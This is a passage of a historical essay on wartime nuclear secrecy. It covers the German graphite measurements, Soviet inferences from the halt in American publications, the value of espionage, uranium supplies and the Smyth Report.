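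Graphite of that density has about 0.084 atoms per barn-centimetre (8.4 × 10²² per cubic centimetre), and Bothe took σₛ to be 4 barns. The capture cross section is then 1/(3 × 0.084² × 4 × 36²), or just over 0.009 barns. Park and colleagues, using more decimal places, get 0.0092 barns.

Bothe and Jensen then asked how much of this absorption came from impurities. They burned 3.6 kg of the graphite, pressed the 3.3 g of ash into a disc and measured how many neutrons it absorbed. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had assumed a value of 3 mb for pure carbon. If impurities in the ash explained the whole gap between that figure and the measurement, the disc should have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed only 7%. The ash accounted for about 1.7 mb, which left 7.5 ± 1 mb for the carbon itself. Bothe concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities could hardly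 serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

### He was wrong about carbon and nearly right about graphite

Bothe's scattering value, σₛ, was too low. Park and colleagues simulated his apparatus with modern data and got 4.93 barns instead of his 4. The capture cross section is calculated with σₛ in the denominator, so his low value made the result too high. With the modern value and a slightly more precise L, the capture cross section of the Siemens graphite falls from 9.2 mb to 7.7 mb. Fermi's group used almost the same scattering value as Bothe, so its later figures for American graphite were also about a fifth too high.

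The ash test misled Bothe much more. Some of the boron in graphite sits inside the carbon crystals, and when the graphite burns, this boron oxidises and escapes with the gas. Bothe reasoned that anything that had survived a furnace at about 2,400 °C would not boil away when the graphite burned at a much lower temperature. A colleague had also looked for boron in an earlier sample and found none. Nobody understood how the boron escaped until the 1950s. Bothe therefore attributed the boron's neutron absorption to the carbon.

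After the war, Heisenberg gave a different explanation, that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment. If the simulation is accurate, that can't be right, because just 1% air would have raised the figure to 17.7 mb.

The table gives the main values, with the corrections that Park and colleagues calculated.

| Material | Source of the value | Original (mb) | Corrected (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
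| Pure carbon | Heisenberg's estimate, 1939 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon | Anderson and Fermi, April 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon | Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Siemens graphite | Bothe and Jensen, January 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX graphite (American) | Fermi's group, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite (American) | Fermi's group, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT graphite (American) | Fermi's group, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

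Anderson and Fermi's value of 3.0 mb for carbon seems to have been accurate by luck. They used four tons of ordinary commercial graphite, which had a capture cross-section of more than 5 mb, and considered only water vapour and nitrogen as possible impurities. Their method also underestimated capture, and the two errors roughly cancelled. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 mb for carbon. The value that Columbia withheld was therefore much too low for the graphite tested, and anyone who had planned a reactor around it would have been too optimistic about ordinary graphite.

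Engineers have to build a reactor from the graphite they have, including its impurities. In April 1940 another member of the German programme, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a carbon reactor would stop multiplying neutrons if the moderator's capture cross section reached 7.8 mb. Bothe's 9.2 mb for the Siemens graphite was over this limit, and the corrected 7.7 mb is barely under it. The 0.1 mb difference means little, since Höcker worked from the poor data of 1940 and assumed infinitely wide plates of uranium and carbon. But the comparison suggests that even a perfect measurement would have shown the Siemens graphite to be barely usable at best.

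### What a published value would have told the Germans

German theorists had been using 3 mb for carbon's neutron absorption cross section for months before Fermi measured it. In December 1939 Heisenberg reported to the Army, which ran the programme, that heavy water and very pure carbon would both work as moderators. By February 1940 he thought that pure carbon would not be enough at 3 mb, though arranging the uranium in plates might help. Höcker calculated that carbon would work with plates, but with about a tenth of the neutron multiplication that heavy water gave. He thought carbon was still worth studying because it was so much easier to get. The Germans therefore already preferred heavy water while using the same value that Columbia was withholding.

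A published measurement would have mattered most in January 1941. Bothe's result contradicted only a theoretical estimate, so he could reasonably conclude that the estimate was wrong. If Fermi's measurement of 3.0 mb had been published, Bothe would have had to explain why two good laboratories disagreed by more than a factor of two, and he would probably have looked harder for impurities.

In March 1940, Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen had already found boron in every commercial coal and graphite they examined, though they had not tested electrographite. Passing 300 amps through the graphite did not drive the boron out. Only carbon they made from sugar or starch was free of boron. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's report, Hanle examined the Siemens graphite itself and found between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms. He calculated that 9 per million would explain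 the entire gap between Bothe's value and Heisenberg's, and suggested that boron might have escaped during the burning. By March 1942 he had narrowed his estimate to between 6 and 8. When Park and colleagues put 7 boron atoms per million and a trace of cadmium into their simulation, the result agreed with Bothe's corrected measurement to within 1%.

Bothe apparently never heard directly about this correction to his work, because the German Army passed reports only to those it thought needed them.

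In a review of the whole programme dated 28 February 1942, Army staff wrote that the graphite contained a little boron, so the true value for carbon was probably lower than Bothe's. They rejected carbon anyway because they thought it practically impossible to make any purer. This is about the closest thing in the record to a test of Weart's claim, because the Army had learned from Hanle roughly what it would have learned from Fermi, and its decision stayed the same.

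It isn't a clean test, though. In December 1941, with German forces failing outside Moscow, the Army told the institutes that it could justify uranium work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future, and it was about to hand the programme back to civilians. Officials reading an American paper in the summer of 1940, just after the fall of France, might have had more patience with a difficult material. But Popp and colleagues date the Army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, before an American paper could easily have reached Berlin. That date is hard to accept as final, because they also base the decision on Bothe's measurement, which came eight months later, and because Bothe was still urging the Army in June 1940 to try a reactor of uranium oxide and carbon.

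### How the Americans got clean graphite

Fermi's value did not settle the question even at Columbia. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Pegram reported in August 1940 that the group's experiments had neither proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi burned some graphite and measured the ash. He too found less than half the capture he expected, 0.53 mb instead of 1.22 mb. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping as vapour. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, replied that any such loss would be small and not worth investigating. A month later Szilard thought work on beryllium and heavy water was more promising.

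Progress with graphite depended on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. A chain reaction needs a k of at least 1. Fermi reported about 0.87 in the autumn of 1941. Everyone agreed that purer materials would raise k, but nobody could guarantee that it would reach 1.

Manufacturers make graphite by baking coke, and the Americans then found that the Speer company in Pennsylvania was using petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery that happened to contain very little boron. Two physicists visited Speer in the winter of 1941–42 and had it leave out some additives that were letting impurities back in. In May 1942 an experimental pile with the new graphite gave a k of 0.995. The physicists then obtained the right to the highest war production rating, Priority X, and the government took over National Carbon's capacity within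 a week. National Carbon raised its furnaces to about 3,000 °C, ran them for twice as long and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The last shipment arrived on 2 December 1942, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago, CP-1, sustained a chain reaction the same day.

This was 32 months after Fermi measured carbon. The better coke had reduced neutron capture by about 1.0 mb. The hotter furnaces reduced it by only another 0.4 mb, mostly by boiling away metal compounds, since heat doesn't remove the boron.

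Germany had no such coke. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, then switched to a changing mixture of cokes made from coal. Its furnaces also reached 3,000 °C by the end of the war, but only because its raw material was getting worse. The steel industry was short of coke too, and would have competed strongly for any good supply. The Americans did not learn to flush boron out with chlorine gas until 1947. On this evidence, Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was infeasible for Germany in 1942 and that rejecting it was reasonable.

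### The case that graphite could have worked

The physicist L. Koester seems to have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944* (1980), he defended Bothe's experiment, as Park and colleagues did, and called it perfect. But he also calculated that a reactor could have been built with Bothe's graphite. If so, the Germans abandoned a usable material, and anything that kept them interested in it might have helped them.

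Park and colleagues don't dispute the physics, but they cite the same calculation as showing that the reactor would have been too much larger than CP-1 to be practical. When k is only slightly above 1, a reactor has to be very large so that few neutrons leak out before causing fission. The radius it needs grows roughly as 1/√(k − 1), so if k − 1 is a quarter as large, the radius doubles and the reactor needs eight times as much uranium and graphite.

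CP-1 was already big, with some 350 tonnes of graphite, 5.6 tonnes of uranium metal and 36 tonnes of uranium oxide, according to Popp and colleagues. Germany produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal in the entire war, and no German experiment contained more than about 6.8 tonnes of oxide. Germany could presumably have produced more, since its programme was small and wasn't trying to build a giant reactor. Still, a heavy-water reactor would have needed less uranium and, being compact, would have been easier to shelter from bombs.

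A 1947 letter is better evidence against Park and colleagues. Erich Höhne, a former director at Siemens, told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer electrographite for scientific work at any time, and that he was surprised nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that Germany could probably have made pure enough graphite if the authorities had taken enough interest. Park and colleagues suspect that Höhne meant a small quantity, purified by heat, which would have left the boron behind. They may well be right, but they are guessing. If nobody asked the manufacturer, the Army's judgment of "practically impossible" was based on little more than Joos's failed attempt and Bothe's remark about what was on sale, which makes its decision look less thorough than Park and colleagues suggest.

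Carbon made from sugar would have been pure enough. In March 1940, Joos proposed that a chemical factory make a few kilograms, a sensible amount for a measurement but about a hundred thousand times too little for a reactor the size of CP-1. The carbon was also a light foam that needed compacting.

Opinion has become more favourable to Bothe. Reed blamed an experimental error in 2020, but the 2026 article Reed wrote with Popp and de Klerk describes the measurement as "absolutely correct". This goes too far, since the figure for graphite was about a fifth too high and the figure for carbon was more than double the true one. But both articles attribute the American advantage to purer raw material, which Germany would not have gained from the publication of a cross section.

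### Plutonium

In a withheld paper, Turner predicted that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new fissionable element. Weart thought the paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans.

German physicists worked out most of what was in Turner's withheld paper without seeing it. In 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Heisenberg's, had the idea of making a bomb from an element produced out of uranium-238. He chose element 93, neptunium, which decays too quickly to be of use. According to Popp and colleagues, he learned of his mistake from McMillan and Abelson's published letter of June 1940, which showed that neptunium turns into a very long-lived element 94. Anyone who knew the published theory of fission could then infer that element 94 would split much as uranium-235 does. Von Weizsäcker therefore had the substance of Turner's paper within weeks or months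 of when it might have appeared, partly because nobody had stopped McMillan and Abelson's letter in time.

In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist outside the Army's programme, outlined a reactor for producing plutonium. If the neptunium letter had also been suppressed, Germany might have lacked a clear statement of the idea until then, a delay of about 14 months. Assuming Houtermans did not need the letter, that is a maximum, since von Weizsäcker could have corrected himself sooner without it.

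Nothing much came of either man's work. The Army's staff praised the prospects of element 94 (plutonium) in the introduction and conclusion of their 1942 review, but the technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret reports, contain no work on it. Without a reactor, physicists needed a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, to make even a trace of plutonium. In 1939 there were 14 in operation worldwide, nine of them in the United States and none in Germany apart from a very small machine in Bonn. Bothe was building one in Heidelberg, but he got no help from the Army and finished it only shortly before the end of the war. Germany captured a working cyclotron in Copenhagen and an unfinished one in Paris. However, Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker blocked a plan to bring the Danish machine to Germany, and Wolfgang Gentner, who was helping to complete the French one, kept the uranium project from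 using it.

Without those machines, German physicists could not easily repeat what Seaborg's group had done at Berkeley. By the end of May 1941 the group had made a tiny sample of plutonium and shown that slow neutrons split it more readily than uranium-235. In July, Ernest Lawrence used these results to suggest to an American review committee that reactors could make plutonium in quantity for a "super bomb". A German official might have found the same experiment persuasive. It was also the withheld American result that Germany was least able to discover for itself.

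The withheld results would probably have come too late to help Germany. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany could have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 only if it had begun an aggressive, well-organised project by about the middle of 1940, and they think success unlikely even then. A paper published in 1941 would have appeared about a year after that date. The estimate is rough because it applies the Manhattan Project's schedule to Germany and assumes no major delays, but that assumption already favours Germany.

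In their view, Germany most lacked a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's of how a bomb would work and how much uranium-235 it needed. Heisenberg gave the explosive half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and described something more like a runaway reactor. No one in the programme did better, so the Army never had a basis for deciding on a bomb project. Frisch and Peierls's calculation stayed secret from Germany for more than five years, but it does not count as withholding because they never meant to publish it.

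### Estimating the delay

The table uses the earlier accounting, in which K is the time until Germany got a result anyway, s is the slack and D is the delay. The publication dates below are guesses, but those for papers already submitted to a journal can't be far off.

| Withheld result | Would have appeared | K | s | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium–graphite reactor should work (Szilard) | Spring 1940 | None: Heisenberg had the idea in December 1939 | Not needed | 0 |
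| Carbon absorbs few neutrons (Anderson and Fermi) | July 1940 | 9 months (Hanle) to 19 months (Army review) | Beyond the end of the war, or 6 months if clean graphite was available | 0, or 3 to 13 months |
| A reactor makes a fissionable element (Turner) | Summer 1940 | Weeks or a few months | Beyond the end of the war | 0 |
| Plutonium exists and undergoes fission (Seaborg's group) | First half of 1941 | Probably until 1945 | Beyond the end of the war | 0 |

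Germany could not have used the plutonium results before the war ended, because it never had a working reactor to make plutonium in. Whether the American measurement of neutron absorption in carbon would have helped depends on whether Germany could have obtained low-boron graphite in bulk. If it could not, it had no use for the measurement. If Höhne was right that the material was readily available, Germany needed the measurement in January 1941, when Bothe made his own, and then went without an explanation of his result for between three months and a little over a year.

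That range treats Hanle's discovery as equal to Fermi's number, but the two weren't quite equal. Hanle showed that boron could explain the high reading, but nobody in Germany went on to measure clean carbon. If only an actual measurement counts, Germany never got the result. The delay also fell in 1941, while the Army was still willing to pay, so even a few months might have mattered more than they would have later. But all of this matters only if clean graphite was available, and most of the evidence indicates that it wasn't.

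Withholding Anderson and Fermi's result also hindered the Allies. The French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 still preferred heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart lists both groups among those whom the result could have led to a different approach.

In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace similarly judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but may not have made much difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This account comes from the institute's summary, *New report*, which adds that nobody has separately vetted her conclusions.

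When Szilard asked Fermi to keep quiet in the spring of 1940, neither man could know what sort of coke Siemens was using, or that the German Army would lose interest within two years. Suppose they had put the chance that Germany could get clean graphite at one in five, and had expected silence to delay its program by a year in that case (both numbers are invented). The expected delay from withholding one paper would then have been about two and a half months. Withholding it was reasonable in 1940, even though the actual delay was probably zero.

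## What the silence told the Soviet Union, and what spies supplied

Szilard and his colleagues withheld their results to keep them from Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. The Soviet Union, which tested one in 1949, had two sources of information about the American work that restrictions on publication could not block. Its physicists could see that the papers had stopped, and its spies copied much of what the papers would have contained, along with a great deal that nobody would have published.

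### How missing papers become information

Physicists in a small field know roughly who else works in it and how often they publish. If several of them stop publishing at the same time, a reader may suspect that they are still working in secret. How strong that suspicion should be depends on how likely they would be to stop publishing for other reasons.

Suppose a Soviet physicist thinks there is a 25% chance that the Americans have a secret bomb project (the numbers here are invented). He publishes a discovery and no American replies. This silence is 90% likely if the project exists, because the people who would have replied are working in secret. But it is also 60% likely if there is no project, since most papers get no reply. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a project rises only to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.45), or 33%. If instead every American fission specialist publishes nothing for a year, which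 might also be 90% likely with a project but only 10% likely without one, the chance rises to 75%.

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak published a paper reporting that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books repeats a story that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. A single unanswered paper was weak evidence of that, and the bookseller also suggests another reason for the silence, Stalin's August 1939 pact with Hitler.

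The silence of the whole field was much better evidence, but by 1942 it too had an innocent explanation. The United States was at war, and its physicists might have left to work on radar. Something like that had happened in the Soviet Union, where nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. An American who reasoned as Flerov did from the lack of Soviet fission papers would have wrongly deduced that a Soviet bomb project existed. The timing supported Flerov's reasoning, however, because the American papers had begun to disappear in mid-1940, well before Pearl Harbor.

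Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue. They could have printed additional harmless papers under the well-known names, but writing them would have taken time, and the authors were busy. The Americans had also announced the censorship publicly, so a foreign reader hardly needed to deduce it.

### When Soviet physicists noticed

Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, dates the Soviet inference to 1940. The review of Holloway's book gives a later date. Flerov had failed to persuade his colleagues or the officials he approached to restart nuclear research. He then found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, concluded that there must be a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account, also puts the discovery in 1942.

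A letter written between those dates supports the later one. In February 1941 Victor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, asked the Soviet defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, for a special uranium laboratory. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) says that uranium-235 could very probably serve as a very powerful explosive, and that Maslov and two colleagues had proposed a way to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Maslov was trying to overcome strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow, so he had every reason to mention a secret American bomb project if physicists already believed there was one. Instead he relied on the results of numerous recent papers, most of them foreign.

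The 1942 date is safer, though one letter can't show that nobody had noticed the silence earlier. This report has no comparable document to support the 1940 date, which may come from confusing the unanswered paper of 1940 with the letter of 1942.

### Whether Flerov's letter moved Stalin

Flerov warned that the results would be so overriding that nobody would need to work out who was to blame for neglecting the work, as translated in *Soviet atomic bomb project*, an online encyclopedia article. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* gives his letter the main credit for what followed. According to this account, Stalin doubted his spies' reports of British and American work until Flerov told him about the missing papers.

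A summary of the MAUD report, the British study that found a bomb feasible, reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941. (Ord dates its dispatch to September, and Holloway its arrival to October.) In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the Soviet Union did nothing with it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and even by the British estimate a bomb was years away. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, also thought the material from his British agents was suspiciously good and might be a trap.

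By the time Flerov wrote, however, Stalin had already heard about the British and American plans from Beria, who first raised them in early 1942, according to a journal review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*. Information about German work on a bomb then arrived by a different route. On 28 September 1942, Stalin signed an order, drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway attributes the order to the intelligence and doesn't mention Flerov's letter. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. The Wilson Center credits both the scientists and the intelligence reports.

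Flerov's letter probably helped a little. Before deciding, Stalin had scientists consulted without telling them about the intelligence. Flerov had reached the same conclusion from open journals, so his letter was a useful check on spies who might be passing on disinformation. But the order came five months after the letter, and in that time the Soviets also had worrying reports of a German project. Maslov had made much the same request a year before Flerov, without intelligence to support it, and was unsuccessful.

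The order of 1942 started a very small project. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist the government chose to run it, had been protecting ships from mines and doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. In 1943 he had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and in September 1944 he was still writing to Beria for more backing. So even if Flerov's letter brought the order forward by six months, it probably brought the bomb forward by much less. In the accounting used earlier, A, the time a rival gains because the silence alerts it, was close to zero.

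### What the spies supplied

The spies' reports were worth far more. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that the latest batch he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages, and by another Soviet estimate the total was 10,000. In the spring of 1943 alone, an unidentified physicist passed on 237 abstracts or summaries of secret American papers. The table lists the main items, with Ord's date for each and the step it served.

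| Received | Kind of information | Step it served | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Summary of the MAUD report: a bomb is feasible | Order to begin research, September 1942 | 1 year |
| Early 1942 | Britain, the United States and Germany are all working on a bomb | The same order | About 8 months |
| March 1943 | A reactor can run on natural uranium | First experimental reactor, December 1946 | 3 years 9 months |
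| March 1943 | Reactors make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb | First production reactor, June 1948 | 5 years 3 months |
| 1945 | Reports from Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, on the plutonium bomb | First test, August 1949 | About 4 years |

The long gaps show how much else the Soviets had to do between learning a fact and getting any result from it. They are not evidence that the Soviets left the information unused, because Kurchatov was designing his reactor from 1943 onwards and had to know that a reactor could work before he began.

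Some of what the spies supplied was not new to Soviet physicists. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the MAUD report's figure of about 25 pounds. Their paper was still unpublished when Germany invaded in June 1941. They had started from a published paper by Peierls on how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should publish it. The Soviets had reached Frisch and Peierls's result of early 1940 by themselves, little more than a year later.

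Kurchatov's strong reaction to the MAUD report in late 1942 is therefore odd. In Holloway's paraphrase, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that very good physicists had clearly written the report. Perhaps he had not taken in the calculation by Zeldovich and Khariton, or had not trusted it. The report also gave the view of a British government committee that had spent a year checking the idea, which is more persuasive than a calculation by two colleagues.

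Keeping their sources secret also hampered the Soviets. Kurchatov could show the stolen documents to almost nobody, so he gave his staff suggestions based on them. This gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition, and many scientists supposed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, did see some of the reports, but he and his colleagues still had to check everything because they couldn't be sure the reports were reliable. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, it helped that the Soviets received the plutonium bomb design from two separate spies, since the FBI was less likely to have planted both.

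### The estimate of one to two years

According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, though it is impossible to know for sure. The two-year figure comes from Rhodes, who bases it mainly on when the Soviets learned of the plutonium route. Spies told them about it in March 1943. Without spies, they would have learned of it 29 months later, when the Americans made it public in August 1945. Rhodes counts this as about two years. He published his estimate in 1995, before most of the several hundred archival documents on Soviet atomic intelligence that Zhang (2023) says appeared around the turn of the century.

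The derivation assumes that each month of earlier knowledge brought the bomb forward by a month. But between March 1943 and August 1945 the Soviet project was a small laboratory with very little uranium. Holloway thinks that even in early 1945 it had at most about a thousand people in total. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400.

If the Soviets had first heard about plutonium and natural-uranium reactors in August 1945, they would have had 16 months to build an experimental reactor by December 1946, when they actually completed theirs. The Americans took about 14 months to get from Fermi's disappointing measurement of 0.87 in the autumn of 1941 to a working reactor, and they had no official history to guide them. The schedule would have been tight for a country in ruins that also had to learn how to make pure graphite. The Soviets would probably have been late, but by months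 rather than two years.

The Los Alamos reports, by contrast, seem at first glance to have arrived well before the Soviets needed them. The Soviets had the design by the autumn of 1945 but didn't have the plutonium to use it until 1949. (Ord dates the most detailed report from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, to October 1945, while the review of Holloway's book mentions a detailed description in June.) Four years seems long enough for good physicists to have designed a bomb themselves while they waited for the plutonium.

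The Soviets could not have done all of this work while they waited, though. Plutonium from a reactor can't be used in the simple gun-type bomb. Physicists discover the reason by measuring samples of plutonium, and the Soviets had none. Holloway says the problem was totally new to them when the intelligence arrived. Without Fuchs, they might have learned of it only after their own reactors were running, in 1947 or 1948. They would then have had to begin the much harder implosion design with the plutonium already on its way. This could easily have delayed them by a year, and possibly longer.

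So one to two years may be about right, but mostly for a different reason from the one Rhodes gives. The plutonium tip of 1943 came long before anyone could act on it. The Los Alamos reports warned the Soviets of a mistake they could otherwise have discovered only once it was expensive. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly calls the gain in speed slight and judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spying.

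The Soviet participants gave the spies a good deal of credit but did not say how many months they had saved. Kurchatov said that intelligence had played a decisive part, according to *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*. His praise needs some discounting, since he answered to Beria, whose agents had collected much of the intelligence. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Lower-ranking scientists had believed that the work was their own, and they found the history hard to take when it came out around the end of the Soviet Union.

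Holloway believes the Soviet Union's physics community was strong enough to use the intelligence and would have gone ahead without it, though more slowly. That seems right, and the schedule supports it. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and he missed that date by two years even though he had the American design well before then.

### Uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get the uranium it needed. It had not prospected for the metal, the known deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped, and the old Czechoslovak mine at Jáchymov would not yield much. During the war the Soviets had asked the United States for a kilogram of purified uranium through the aid programme that also supplied trucks and food. The Americans sent the uranium but made sure it was impure.

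General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was trying to corner the world's supply of uranium and thorium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of it. American troops had removed some 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that was about to become the Soviet zone, and American bombers had hit the plant that made uranium metal for the German project. Soviet intelligence knew that the Americans wanted to keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium.

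In May 1945 the Soviets sent their own group to Germany. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt and shipped it home. Such oxide is about 85% uranium by weight, so this was enough for a graphite reactor that needed around 50 tonnes. Khariton said that, according to Kurchatov, the find had saved them a year.

Ord says the year was saved on the first plutonium reactor, but Holloway, who spoke to Khariton, says it was saved on the experimental reactor of December 1946. If Holloway is right, the saving for the bomb as a whole was smaller. The production reactor came 18 months later and needed much more uranium (the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes). The Soviets got most of theirs from large deposits they found in 1946 in the Erzgebirge, in their zone of Germany, and may have lost some of that year waiting for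 the uranium. The one-year figure is also third-hand in print, although all three men were in a position to know.

Even so, it is the best available check on the estimate for spying. If 100 tons of ore brought the first reactor forward by a year, then a shortage of uranium had been holding it up, and knowing about reactors earlier would not have started it any sooner. The two savings also can't simply be added together. The Soviet Union would hardly have sent physicists to look for uranium in the rubble without a bomb project, and that project existed partly because of the spies.

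By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet atomic project in one way or another, according to official figures that Holloway cites. Roughly half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. About 200,000 were mining in Eastern Europe, and over 100,000 more were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. The weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium centre together had about 100,000.

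By Ord's figures, a uranium-235 bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, while the plutonium programme used 500 tonnes to make several bombs, so a shortage of ore gave the Soviet Union little reason to prefer plutonium. This makes it doubtful that the stolen design undermined the American attempt to control uranium by opening up the plutonium route to a country with only poor ore, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues. Plutonium was the quicker route for the Soviets, who had trouble with their separation plants and produced no highly enriched uranium in them until 1951. The plutonium programme had difficulties too, including a problem that shut the first production reactor for a year.

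### Papers that nobody read in time

Until spies told them about plutonium in 1943, Soviet physicists missed at least one important result that the Americans had failed to suppress, McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium. The letter had been in print for two years and would have been useful to Flerov when he searched the American journals in 1942 for papers that weren't there.

The review of Holloway's book offers part of an explanation. Soviet nuclear physicists were used to hearing about Western discoveries late. Their first cyclotron went into normal operation only at the end of 1940, so they were hardly equipped to pursue new elements, and Germany invaded in June 1941.

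The same physicists used Peierls's paper on critical mass at once, because Zeldovich and Khariton were calculating when a chain reaction would run and the paper gave a method. No Soviet physicist was yet asking what became of uranium-238 in a reactor. It is hard to judge which papers to withhold, because a paper's usefulness to a rival depends on what people in that country are working on that year.

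A similar case may have occurred in the other direction. Ord says that the Soviets correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite would be and published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940. He adds that the countries that would have benefited seem not to have noticed. If so, German physicists could have read something like Fermi's secret result in an American journal before Bothe took his measurement. Suppressing Fermi's value is then still less likely to have changed the German programme, though physicists in Heidelberg might have trusted a Soviet paper less than one by Fermi.

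### The Smyth Report

The American government published Smyth's official history of the bomb project within a week of Hiroshima, on 11 or 12 August 1945, depending on the account. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls it "one of the more improbable things to come out of World War II" in *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report* (2016).

Groves himself had commissioned the Smyth Report. Tens of thousands of project workers were about to go home, and reporters were already looking for them. He wanted to define clearly what they could discuss, so that he could prosecute anyone who said more. Otherwise, he said, the leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". Officials also felt that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and they expected the Soviets to get most of the information fairly easily anyway.

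Smyth described isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium. He left out implosion and other technical points, including reactor poisoning, in which a fission product builds up inside a reactor and absorbs so many neutrons that the reaction may stop. But a sentence about poisoning got into the first edition by mistake, and the Americans removed it from the second. Some months later the Soviets compared the two editions sentence by sentence, found the deletion and realised that the subject was important.

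The deletion gave the Soviets much better evidence than Flerov had, because an editor who cuts a single technical sentence from an official report within weeks usually has a reason, whereas a physicist may stop publishing because he has changed jobs or joined the navy. The Soviets could also read the deleted sentence itself. If the Americans had left it in, it would have been one sentence among thousands, although a careful reader might still have noticed it.

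Groves's critics thought he had given away far too much. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, says the two sides disagreed about what would help someone build a bomb. Groves cared most about advanced technical secrets. His critics thought a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline, including which methods had worked and what they had cost. Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong" for the late 1940s.

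A government starting a bomb programme needs the outline first, because it has to decide which plants to build before it can build any of them. Stalin ordered his crash programme within nine days of the report's release, so the outline was useful to him immediately. The fine details of the bomb had slack, because they could wait until there was some plutonium. But Holloway says that the Soviets pursued every path, as the Americans had, and a country that tries everything gains less from knowing what worked.

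Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because their spies had already told them much of it, and that it mainly confirmed intelligence they did not fully trust. Gordin describes Soviet engineers using it as a checklist of problems and a textbook. Both accounts can be true of different readers. Kurchatov was among the handful of people who had the spies' information, and he couldn't hand the stolen papers to the thousands of engineers and workers joining the project, but he could give them a published book.

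Groves's position also looks better given that he had no idea of the extent of Soviet spying in August 1945. The Smyth Report omitted the plutonium bomb design, the information the Soviets would have found hardest to work out in time. The omission would have had some value if Fuchs and others had not given them the design.

### Knowing that it could be done

Everyone who heard about Hiroshima learned that an atomic bomb was possible. Ord calls this a single bit of information, and one of the most important secrets of the war. He compares a bomb programme to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government could spend a fortune and then find that it had not spent enough, or that a bomb was impossible.

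In the simplest model, a government should pursue a bomb if pV is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of having the bomb and C is the cost of the program. If p is 0.2, the bomb has to be worth more than five times its cost. Once another country has exploded one, p is close to 1 and the bomb only has to be worth more than it costs. News of the explosion can therefore persuade a finance ministry to fund a program, even though it contains no information about how to make a bomb.

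According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin responded to Hiroshima by setting up a special committee on 20 August 1945 and turning the research project into a high-priority industrial effort. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

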